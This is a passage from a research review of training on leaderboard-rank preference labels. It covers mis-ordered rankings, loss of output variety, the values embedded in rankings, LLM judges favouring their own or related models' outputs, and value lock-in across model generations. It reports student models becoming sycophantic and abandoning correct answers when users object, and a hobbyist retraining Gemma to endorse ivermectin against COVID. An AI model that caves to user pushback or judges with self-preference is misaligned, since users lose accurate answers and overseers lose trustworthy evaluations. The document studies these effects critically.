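These problems can affect training data in two ways. The simpler one is that the leaderboard may rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose voters would prefer model A to model B in 64% of decided comparisons, a true lead of 100 points, but the leaderboard lists B first. Labels based on rank will then agree with voters only 36% of the time. The mistake applies to every pair drawn from these two models, so collecting more pairs doesn't help.

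The student then learns the opposite of what the developer intended. The best-fitting reward, ln(p_C/p_R), changes sign when the chosen and rejected models are swapped. In the earlier example, training with β = 1 raised the share of the student's answers that offered further help from 40% to 80%. With the two models swapped, that share would fall to 10%. If the trait were getting sums right, the student would become much worse at arithmetic. Soft labels wouldn't prevent this, because they would come from the same wrong scores.

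A swap this large is hard to produce by luck or private testing. An error of 38 points, the gap between the two versions of Aya Vision 32B, can reverse the order of two models only if their true scores are less than 38 points apart. In the worst case, the labels would agree with voters about 45% of the time instead of 55%. Reversing a 100-point lead takes a larger error, which could happen if the leaderboard entry isn't the model the developer is using.

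The number of affected pairs depends on how the developer chooses models. If one of 55 models rises 15 places without deserving it, 15 of its 54 pairings are in the wrong order, but these are about 1% of all 1,485 pairings. A developer who draws pairs from the whole pool would hardly notice, but one who uses a single pair for the entire dataset could get every label from a pair in the wrong order.

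Choosing two models that are far apart in the ranking protects against most of these errors. It also helps to check that the model writing the answers has the same settings as the ranked one. The April 2026 version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, allowed developers to choose a system prompt for the test. Someone who later used the model without that prompt might have got noticeably different answers.

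The second case is harder to detect because the order is correct. Suppose A again leads by 100 points, but 80 come from style and only 20 from content. The labels agree with voters 64% of the time, as the formula predicts, and a new round of voting would confirm them. But if both answers had the same style, voters would choose A's only 53% of the time. The labels therefore reflect style much more than content, and the student will probably learn the style.

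Whether this is an error depends on what the developer wants. Clear formatting helps readers, and a student that imitates it may please the same voters. But imitating formatting is a poor way to learn facts or reasoning. A style-controlled ranking doesn't solve this, because the answers still differ in style. Limiting the difference in length between the two answers, as the Olmo 3 developers did for some of their pairs, addresses the problem more directly.

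None of these studies trained a student on labels from a manipulated ranking. Fleisig and colleagues, Hays and colleagues and Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured only the effects on the leaderboard, and the Cohere students learned from Arena conversations rather than from model ranks. The closest evidence comes from the experiments with reversed labels, which used model size as a substitute for rank. Reversed labels lowered the score of Geng and colleagues' student by 0.7 points on average with two Llama models, and that of Blank and colleagues' student by 17 points on MMLU with Qwen3 32B and 0.6B. Those two Qwen models are so far apart that no plausible leaderboard error would swap them, so the 0.7-point loss is probably the better guide to the harm a manipulated ranking would do.

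## Whether shared rankings make models more alike

Even an honest ranking could do harm if every developer follows it, because different models might become more alike in their answers or abilities. This is called homogenization, but people use the word for several changes that need separate evidence. A single model can start giving much the same answer every time. Different models can give the same answers as one another. Developers can also build up the same strengths, so that users gain little by switching. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, one model might always tell the same joke while another always tells a different one.

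### How much variety a single model loses

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how the variety of Olmo 3 7B's answers changed during training. At each stage, the model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, ranging from maths to story writing. A program turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. The variety of a set of answers is one minus their average similarity. The table shows how much variety was left after each stage, compared with the base model, which has had only pretraining.

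| Version of Olmo 3 7B | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

Think's preference stage, which used only rank-labelled pairs, removed about a tenth of the variety left after SFT. Instruct's preference stage, where only about half the data was rank-labelled, removed more than a third. Think had much less variety left to lose, so this comparison doesn't show that rank labels reduce variety less than a judge's labels do. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep loss during SFT to its training answers, which came from just two models. Instruct's SFT stage started from Think's SFT version and regained some of the lost variety, probably because its training answers came from more sources.

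Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When the researchers compared only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but 83% remained on IFEval. In story writing, both finished models kept only about 37% of the base model's variety, although an AI judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. Asking a model the same question several times also helps less when its answers are similar. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K score by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time.

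Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, also found that most of the similarity was present before preference training. They gave 100 open-ended prompts to two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, and collected 50 answers per prompt. After SFT, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most prompts, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. Nearly the same prompts had the most repetitive answers after SFT and at the end of training. Preference training, whether on judged or rank-labelled pairs, therefore seems to add to a loss of variety that mostly happens earlier.

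### Whether different models give the same answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected the 100 prompts in *Artificial Hivemind* from about 26,000 open-ended questions that real users had asked a chatbot. Typical prompts ask for a metaphor about time or a motto for a social media page. More than 70 models each wrote 50 answers to every prompt, and the main analysis covers 25 of those models.

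When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. For pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.82 with Alibaba's Qwen-Max and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

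These figures sound extreme because two answers to unrelated prompts have a similarity of only about 0.11. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a fair baseline, since any two answers to one question will share its topic and vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) built a stricter baseline from the original answers of 43 models. They used pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas. An average similarity of 0.71 between two models therefore needn't mean that they had the same ideas.

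Some of the effect remains under the stricter test. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8, compared with the 61% that Jiang and colleagues report for answers from the same model, even with sampling settings designed to increase variety. Their measure of how well the models blend together is similarly ambiguous. Among the 50 most similar answers to a prompt, they found about eight different models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that the number would be about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. It would be one if the models had nothing in common.

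Time metaphors are the best-known example, and their concentration is obvious without embeddings. An AI system that read the 43 models' answers found a river in 90% of them. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has measured how often they would do so given the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to measure this with a small group of paid online workers, but discarded the results because they suspected AI had written most of the answers. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested. Telling the models to write like a poet known for startling imagery made the most common idea less dominant, though it didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas.

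Jiang and colleagues do not settle what causes the similarity between models. Fortier and colleagues partly answer this by finding the same favourites in base models. They had three base models complete a text that began "Sure! Happy to help." and then introduced a metaphor.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
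| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

No leaderboard or preference dataset can have produced these matches directly, but one may have done so indirectly, since recent pretraining data contains a good deal of text from earlier chatbots. Fortier and colleagues suspect that this happened with Qwen3, whose preferences settled with less prompting than those of the other models.

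Jiang and colleagues also asked whether the systems that label preference data can recognise several equally good answers. They had 25 people judge each item, for a total of 31,250 ratings and comparisons, and compared the average human judgement with the scores of six reward models and four AI judges. Agreement fell when the answers were of similar quality and when people disagreed with each other. Some of this drop is purely statistical. If all the answers in a group have nearly the same human rating, small errors matter more and the correlation falls, even if the judge is as accurate as before. The concern is still reasonable, because a reward model that gives different scores to equally good answers trains the student to favour one of them for no good reason. Rank labels always do this when answers are equally good, because they never allow a tie.

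### Competing for the same votes

Leaderboards could also make models more alike without anyone training on the rankings, by rewarding every developer for the same things. *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility* (Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) illustrates this with an example in which an existing model offers users a value of 5 on each of two tasks. A developer enters the market with a new model and can divide 12 points of value between the tasks. Users choose a model for each task according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so they usually, but not always, pick the better one.

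| New model's value on the two tasks | Average win rate | Weighted win rate, both tasks | What users get, both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 73% | 8.8 | 11.5 |
| 12 and 0 | 50% | 12.0 | 17.0 |

A developer who wants the highest win rate makes the model slightly better than its rival at everything. Users would be much better off with a specialist, since they could use each model for a different task. Once a model wins nearly every vote on a task, further improvement there barely raises its win rate, however much users would benefit. Donahue and Raghavan therefore propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies the chance of being picked by the value of the answer and gives the specialist the higher score.

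Under plain win rate, a weak newcomer can do better by concentrating on one task. With only 8 points to divide, a specialist would win 48% of the time and an even split 27%. Donahue and Raghavan prove that a strong enough newcomer maximizes its win rate by winning equally often on every task. They also consider two existing models whose developers each make a small improvement on one task. Under plain win rate, both developers choose the task on which the models are closest, because a small improvement there changes the most votes.

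The weighted version would be harder to run because voters would have to rate how good an answer is as well as choose the one they prefer, and people are less reliable at rating than at choosing. The example also assumes that every developer finds every task equally easy to improve on.

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, drop this assumption. In their game, each developer i divides its investment x_i among several abilities. A production function F_i, which can differ between developers, turns the investment into ability scores θ_i = F_i(x_i). Each developer then tries to maximize

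average over rivals j of Σ_k w_k · σ(θ_ik − θ_jk) − c(total investment)

where θ_ik is developer i's score on ability k, w_k is the weight of that ability in the ranking, and c is the cost of investing. The sum is the developer's chance of beating rival j. The researchers look for equilibria, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own investment.

If two developers have the same production function, there is an equilibrium in which they build identical abilities. Under some further conditions, similar functions lead to similar abilities. Differences survive when each developer has a large enough comparative advantage. In one of the paper's examples, two abilities count equally, and each developer gets four times as much from investing in its own speciality as in the other's. Each invests only in its speciality, winning two thirds of the time there and one third of the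 time in the other's. A little more investment in the weaker ability would raise a developer's win rate by only half of what the investment costs, so neither has a reason to diversify.

The choice of weights can still make models alike when their developers have different production functions. In another example, the two developers have very different strengths, but one ability carries 65% of the weight. Both put all their effort into that ability, and their models end up with almost identical profiles.

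### What happened on Arena

Raman and colleagues then examined Arena ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 in eight categories, including coding, maths and creative writing. For each developer's best model, they subtracted the model's overall strength and each category's average difficulty from its ratings, leaving a profile of its relative strengths and weaknesses.

The profiles of different developers were no more alike than randomly shuffled ones, with an average similarity of −0.048 against −0.051. This is little evidence against models becoming more alike, because subtracting each category's average also removes any profile that all developers share and forces the average similarity to be near zero.

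In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer was above its expected level in every quarter or below it in every quarter. For instance, Anthropic was consistently weaker in the English category than its overall strength would suggest, and Cohere was stronger in creative writing. Google's and Meta's models were both relatively strong in creative writing, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were relatively strong in following instructions. But these differences first grew and then shrank, so developers have recently become less specialized.

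If shared rankings make models more alike, one reason may be that developers work on their models' weaknesses. Across 106 cases in which a developer's top model was replaced, each additional 10 points by which the old model trailed its best rival in a category was associated with about 4.8 points more improvement in that category. Chance errors in the ratings would also produce this kind of pattern, because an unluckily low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but Raman and colleagues estimate that they account for only about 1 of the 4.8 points.

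Overall performance has converged. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top-ranked model's lead over the tenth shrank by 53%, over the twentieth by 61% and over the fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4. Labels based on the leading models' ranks have therefore become less reliable.

At the same time, users have spread across more models. Raman and colleagues analyzed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. They calculated the effective number of models, meaning the number of equally popular models that would produce the same concentration of use. It grew 2.4 times between January 2025 and August 2026, and the corresponding number of developers grew 2.7 times. If the models had become interchangeable, users might have settled on the cheapest. But OpenRouter handles only part of AI use,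 and some of its traffic comes from automatic routing.

These findings fit Raman and colleagues' game better than the simplest version of Donahue and Raghavan's, because developers have caught up with one another without losing all their particular strengths. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the findings don't show that the leaderboard caused any of this. The findings also can't show the kind of sameness that Jiang and colleagues studied, since two models with quite different strengths in maths and coding could still both compare time to a river.

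### What a shared chosen model would add

Competition for votes affects which abilities developers work on. Rank-labelled pairs could affect models more directly, because developers who use the same two models to build their pairs give their students the same reward, ln(p_C/p_R). Researchers already tend to choose similar models. Qwen models wrote the chosen answers in Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the rank-labelled half of Olmo 3 Instruct's data, and two of Curci and colleagues' single-pair datasets.

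The same push doesn't necessarily make students more alike, however. For two students A and B trained on the same pairs with the same β, the formula for DPO's optimum gives

ln(π*_A(y)/π*_B(y)) = ln(π_ref,A(y)/π_ref,B(y)) + constant

The terms for the chosen and rejected models cancel. Training multiplies both students' odds of showing a trait by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds stays the same. The difference in percentage points can change, depending on where the students started and how large the factor is. In the earlier example about offers of further help, training at β = 1 multiplied a student's odds by 6. The table applies this to two students that rarely make such offers.

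| | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 5% | 24% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| Student B | 20% | 60% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| Difference | 15 points | 36 points | 25 points | almost none |

A moderate push from DPO more than doubles the difference between the students, and a very strong one removes it. SFT would instead pull both students towards the chosen model's rate of 60%. So a shared chosen model is a more obvious cause of similarity in SFT than in DPO, unless DPO training drives a trait close to 100%.

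A little evidence comes from real student models. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 started from different base models and acquired the same sycophancy from the Olmo preference data. But the difference between their rates of giving in grew slightly, from 1.1 to 3.0 points, and sycophancy is only one trait.

Base models may also limit what shared data can do. Fortier and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a small SFT dataset to which they had added one odd metaphor per topic, such as time as a sandwich. When they asked for a metaphor about time, the model didn't use the sandwich, and 48% of its answers were about rivers. It began to use the odd metaphor only when the dataset contained five to seven copies. A single copy was enough to make a metaphor much more common if the model already tended to use it. If preference training works the same way, a shared chosen model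 will mostly strengthen habits that many base models share. That is uncertain, because a hundred thousand preference pairs are a far stronger influence than one sentence.

No published experiment seems to have measured whether students trained on the same chosen and rejected models become more alike than students trained on different ones. A straightforward test would use five students from different families and five pairs of models with about the same quality delta, each pairing a larger and a smaller model from one family. Training every student on every pair, with the same prompts and settings, would give 25 trained students. All 25 would then answer new open-ended prompts.

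Comparing the answers of different students gives 50 combinations in which both learned from the same pair and 200 in which they learned from different pairs. If sharing a pair makes students more alike, the 50 should be more similar on average than the 200. Metaphors the students already shared wouldn't distort the result, and neither would any general effect of DPO or the prompts, because the same students appear in both groups. Someone would have to read the answers and record the ideas in them, since embeddings can't reliably distinguish a shared idea from a shared topic. A second set of runs, using only SFT on the chosen answers, would show whether imitation makes students more alike than DPO does, as the formula suggests. Geng and colleagues trained 21 students for a single experiment, so an academic group could probably afford this.

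## Whose values a ranking carries, and whether later models keep them

When a developer labels preference pairs by rank, whoever made the ranking decides which answer counts as better. This hardly matters when one model is clearly better, but the order of closely matched models depends more on the evaluators' tastes. A student trained on that order may pick up those tastes and pass them on to the next model.

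### Three rankings and who decides them

| | Arena | compar:IA | AHA leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Anyone who visits and votes | Anyone who visits and votes, mostly in French | One developer, who picks the reference models |
| What raises a model's score | Winning votes | Winning votes and favourable reactions | Agreeing with the reference models |
| Subjects | Whatever users ask | Whatever users ask, with much science and schoolwork | Health, nutrition, bitcoin, faith and other disputed matters |

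The French government launched compar:IA in October 2024 because preference data is scarce in most languages other than English. It works much like Arena, with users voting on two anonymous answers. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of the data was in French (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). In one large public dataset from Arena's early days, French made up only 1.5% of conversations. The government has published a Bradley–Terry leaderboard based on compar:IA since November 2025.

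This gives French speakers a ranking of their own, but the voters aren't a representative sample of France. The site requires no account and collects no data on age, education or profession, so nobody can reweight the votes to match the population. Its users lean towards people already interested in AI, and many come through schools. An online platform for digital skills was expected to bring in more than 1.5 million students in 2026 alone. Prompts about science, technology and education make up 32% of the total, while confidential work is rare because the government may publish any prompt. A model that explains homework well could therefore outrank one that drafts better contracts. Termignon and colleagues also warn that voters may favour longer, more confident answers with more emojis, so style may still bias a ranking based on French conversations.

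Prolific's *HUMAINE* controls who votes by recruiting more than 20,000 participants from chosen demographic groups, so it can check whether those groups would rank the models differently. But its 21,352 judgements cover 27 models, an average of only about 61 per possible pair, so comparisons within a single group rely on few votes.

The AHA ("AI–human alignment") leaderboard scores models by comparing their answers with those of reference models that its author, a developer who posts as etemiz, treats as the truth. It doesn't use votes, because etemiz thinks public opinion is often a poor guide to what benefits people. According to *AHA Leaderboard* (2025), each tested model answers about 1,000 questions, most of them controversial and answerable with yes or no. Two other models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, then compare its answers with the reference answers. In the forerunner, *The AHA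 Indicator* (2025), a matching answer earned +1 and a differing one −1. Etemiz is gradually removing uncontroversial questions, so the score increasingly depends on disputed ones.

One reference model, Satoshi 7B, specialises in bitcoin but also serves as the reference for health. Others come from Mike Adams and cover health and herbs. Etemiz built two more, one trained only on posts from Nostr, a social network whose members etemiz considers truth-seeking, and another, PickaBrain, trained on sources that etemiz and a few friends selected. A model therefore ranks higher on this leaderboard when its answers match the views of etemiz and a few like-minded developers.

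The author accepts that the leaderboard is "somewhat subjective" and hopes to replace the home-made reference models with other people's. Still, a score looks like an objective measurement. In May 2025, etemiz (2025) gave Grok 3 a score of 42, Llama 4 Maverick 45 and Qwen 3 41, and noted that the ranking seemed unrelated to other leaderboards. In the same post, etemiz converted the average score into a 20% chance of doom by assuming that a score of 50 meant 10% and a score of 20 meant 50%.

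### Training towards one person's ranking

Writing on Nostr as someone (2025), etemiz reported using the AHA leaderboard to guide training and raising Gemma 3's score from 42 to 55. Asked whether ivermectin cures COVID-19, the original Gemma correctly answered that large trials hadn't confirmed a significant benefit. The retrained model answered, "Yes, but suppressed. Use your wisdom." The AHA scale counts this change as an improvement, from −1 to +1. Retraining also changed the model's explanation for living cells from evolution to a designer. But the retrained model also refused to sacrifice human life for scientific knowledge, which the original had been willing to do.

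The author trained several copies of the model, each on a separate graphics card with a different dataset. As in breeding, copies with higher alignment scores were more likely to be selected for another round. The author sometimes averaged the parameters of the best copies. In another post, etemiz described an automated search for a higher AHA score and said the goal was to make Gemma "based, anti woke, wise, beneficial and then some".

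Later models continued in this direction. *Curation is All You Need* (2025) reports that Qwen 3 went from about 0.1 to about 0.5 on the author's alignment scale in roughly a month. Its training data came from more than 200 hand-picked people and about 8,000 social media accounts that an algorithm selected. In *Ostrich 27B*, etemiz reports that a 2026 model averaged 71% on a newer set of tests. The developers also wanted to use their own model, instead of an unmodified Qwen, to help expand their datasets, so the next model would learn partly from text the previous one had written.

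None of these posts proposes training on preference pairs that use the top-ranked models' answers as chosen and the bottom-ranked models' as rejected. The score only decided which copies to train further, and those copies learned from the curated text. Such pairs would spread the author's preferences more widely, because rank would decide the preferred answer to every prompt, including those that have nothing to do with medicine or bitcoin.

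### Two electorates with the same ranking

Counting more people's votes avoids dependence on one person's views, but a single ranking can still hide the preferences of a large minority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six models, A to F, and two imaginary electorates. In the divided electorate, 60% of voters rank the models from A to F, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. The mixed electorate has ten groups of equal size, each with its own order.

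In both electorates, exactly 60% of voters prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to F, and so on for all 15 pairs of models. A Bradley–Terry model uses only these percentages, so it produces the same ranking, A to F, for both.

| | Divided electorate | Mixed electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who prefer A to F | 60% | 60% |
| Voters whose favourite is A, B or C | 60% | 100% |
| Pairs on which a voter agrees with the ranking | All 15 or none | Between 7 and 13 of 15 |

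In the mixed electorate, the ranking works perfectly for someone who tries the top three models. In the divided one, 40% of people would find only the three models they like least. Labels based on this ranking would agree with 60% of voters in either case, but the same people lose every comparison in the divided electorate, while every group wins some in the mixed one. A student model trained on the divided electorate's labels would move steadily away from what those people want, and the agreement rate would not show this.

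Haghtalab and colleagues propose a ranking that gives such minorities a place near the top. For every list of the top k models, they require that

share of users who prefer an outside model to all k models ≤ 1/k

for each model outside the list. This condition is called local stability. In the divided electorate, the limit for the top three is 33%, and 40% prefer F to all of A, B and C, so the ranking fails. Moving F up to second place fixes it. Everybody then finds a favourite among the first two.

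The method builds a list in rounds, each time adding models that suit users dissatisfied with the earlier choices. To produce a ranking, it builds lists of one, two, four, eight and more models, then adds the new models from each list to the ranking in that order. The mathematical guarantee is weak because it allows the share of dissatisfied users to reach about 64 times the 1/k limit, so it guarantees nothing for a list of fewer than 64 models.

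In simulations, the method did much better than its guarantee. The researchers took the top 20 models from a public Arena dataset and created simulated users whose preferences followed the rankings in 20 categories of prompts. When these users closely followed their category's ranking, the ordinary Bradley–Terry order broke the condition for the top four and the top five, while the method's rankings met it for lists of every length. However, the simulated users differed only by subject, and people who ask about different subjects don't necessarily have different values. On a real site, the method would also need each user to answer several comparisons, chosen based on their earlier answers.

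This kind of ranking would be a poor source of preference labels because it's meant for people who will try several models. F's second place in the divided electorate doesn't mean that F is better than B, and if a developer labelled F's answers as chosen over B's, 60% of voters would disagree. A developer who wants to serve both groups would do better to train two students, or one that adapts to the user, than to look for one correct order.

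### When the judge is related to the winner

Many rankings, such as AlpacaEval's, depend on an AI judge instead of voters, so they partly reflect the judge's own values. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that language models comparing news summaries tended to score their own higher than others that people considered equally good. Fine-tuning a model to recognise its own writing also strengthened this preference. The human ratings matter here because a judge may prefer its own answers when they really are better, which isn't bias.

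The bias also extends to models that have learned from the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where the model that writes a student's training data is related to the model that judges the student. They can be the same model, a model and its derivative, or members of the same family. In the main experiments, students learned from answers by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, and the same three models then judged the students. The judges often favoured their own students, although the effect was close to zero for some combinations. It was much smaller when students learned through DPO than through SFT.

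The judges were poor at identifying which answers came from their students, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on explicit recognition. More likely, the student has picked up a style or a way of organising answers that the judge scores highly in any model's output. The bias is also hard to spot because the judge and the student can have different names and come from different companies.

Through preference leakage, a judge's preferences can reach models it has never judged. Suppose a leaderboard uses GPT-4o as its judge, and a developer climbs it by training a model on GPT-4o's answers. Another developer sees the high rank and uses that model to write the chosen answers for a new student. The student then learns to exaggerate habits that came from GPT-4o, although its developer never used GPT-4o. Each step is plausible, but nobody has measured the whole chain.

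The AHA leaderboard has a similar problem because its author selects the training data for both the new models and some of the reference models. The two groups' answers should therefore agree more often, even if neither group becomes more accurate.

### A feedback loop through users

If each new model learns from the judgements or outputs of the last, one evaluator's preferences could persist long after anyone chose them. This is called value lock-in. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a version involving users, in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with more authority, and later learn from the people they have influenced.

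In their mathematical model, each person estimates an unknown quantity from noisy observations and an AI's opinion, which is itself based on what people believe. Suppose the group's average guess is ten points too high. If the AI repeats that guess and people treat it as independent evidence, they become more certain of it and pay less attention to new observations. If people and the AI trust each other strongly enough, the group can settle on the wrong number permanently.

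Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played both the users and the assistant, and the range of ideas narrowed over time. This shows that the loop can narrow ideas, but language models may be unusually quick to agree, and Jiang and colleagues found them repetitive even without feedback.

The evidence from real people comes from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The variety of ideas in these conversations fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. The timing is consistent with the hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or different tasks, and nobody assigned users to versions at random. The data also covers only half of the loop, because a drop after a release may show that a model influenced its users, but not that those users then made the next model narrower.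 Nor does talking about fewer things show that users hold fixed values or false beliefs.

Rankings could complete the loop more directly. If people get used to a style of answer and vote for it on Arena, models with that style rise in the rankings, and developers who label preference pairs by rank train new models to use it even more. Qiu and colleagues didn't study rankings or preference pairs, so their results are at most indirect evidence for this.

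### One trait over several generations

The formula for DPO's optimum shows how a trait could grow without any user involved. In the earlier example, one round of training raised the share of answers that offer further help from 40% to 80%. Now suppose the new model ranks above its predecessor, as new versions usually do. The developer uses this order for the next round, with the new model's answers as chosen and the old model's as rejected, and starts from the new model. With β = 1, the optimum for generation n + 1 is

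π_(n+1)(y) ∝ π_n(y) · π_n(y)/π_(n−1)(y)

so each round multiplies the odds of the trait by the same factor as the round before. That factor was 6.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Odds of the trait | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| Generation 1 | C over R | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Generation 2 | Generation 1 over the original | 24 to 1 | 96% |
| Generation 3 | Generation 2 over generation 1 | 144 to 1 | 99.3% |

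This can happen even if nobody likes the trait. The new model may have risen in the ranking because it got better at maths, but the labels also reward everything else that changed. If the first round had made the trait rarer, later rounds would have made it rarer still. With SFT, by contrast, a student that imitated generation 1 perfectly would stay at 80%.

A later correction also gets harder if it relies on the student's own answers. Suppose a developer has the student write five answers to a prompt and asks a judge to pick the best. If the student offers further help in 80% of its answers, all five would include the offer about a third of the time. At 99.3%, all five would include it for 97% of prompts, and a judge who dislikes the habit would have no answer without it to choose.

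This result is calculated, not measured, and it assumes that every round reaches the exact optimum and that no other training stage affects the trait. Blank and colleagues' measurements show that a student can be more sycophantic than both of its teachers after one generation, but they don't show what would happen in later generations. No published study appears to have followed rank-labelled training over several generations. *Direct Nash Optimization* used repeated rounds, but with judged pairs. The AHA author's Gemma models also went through many rounds and were selected by score, but they learned from curated text instead of preference pairs.

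### What could stop a trait from growing

Developers don't usually train successive generations of models only on the previous generation's rank. New human votes are the most obvious correction. If people get tired of an assistant that ends 96% of its answers with the same offer, they can vote for its competitors, and it loses the rank that made it the chosen model. This works only for traits that voters notice, and someone who asks Olmo 3 a single maths question won't find out that it abandons correct answers when a user objects.

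New human data may also be less independent of AI than it looks, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected of their paid workers' answers. AI is less likely to affect a vote than a written answer, but years of reading chatbot responses could still change what voters expect from a good answer.

Changing the judge is another way to keep one evaluator's errors from building up. The Allen Institute did so between Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, but both judges came from OpenAI. Since judges can score outputs from their own model family higher, a judge from another company would probably be a better safeguard, though it wouldn't remove preferences that most current models share.

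Rules that check answers in maths and code should limit how much a bad ranking harms a model's abilities. They protect its manners and values much less, because they don't check those. Reinforcement learning that relied partly on such rules left Olmo 3 about as sycophantic as before.

The strongest argument against permanent lock-in is that developers can change a trait deliberately once they know about it. In the example, one round with the labels reversed would take the share from 96% back to 80%. Real corrections can have side effects. For example, accuracy fell when Blank and colleagues reversed the Qwen labels.

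With a few consumer graphics cards and about two months of training, the AHA author changed Gemma's answer on soy as a substitute for meat from a cautious "yes" to a firm "no", which is further evidence that a released model's views aren't fixed. The answers changed gradually and sometimes moved back before the "no" appeared. Anyone with the model's weights could use the same method to undo the false claim about ivermectin or introduce another one.
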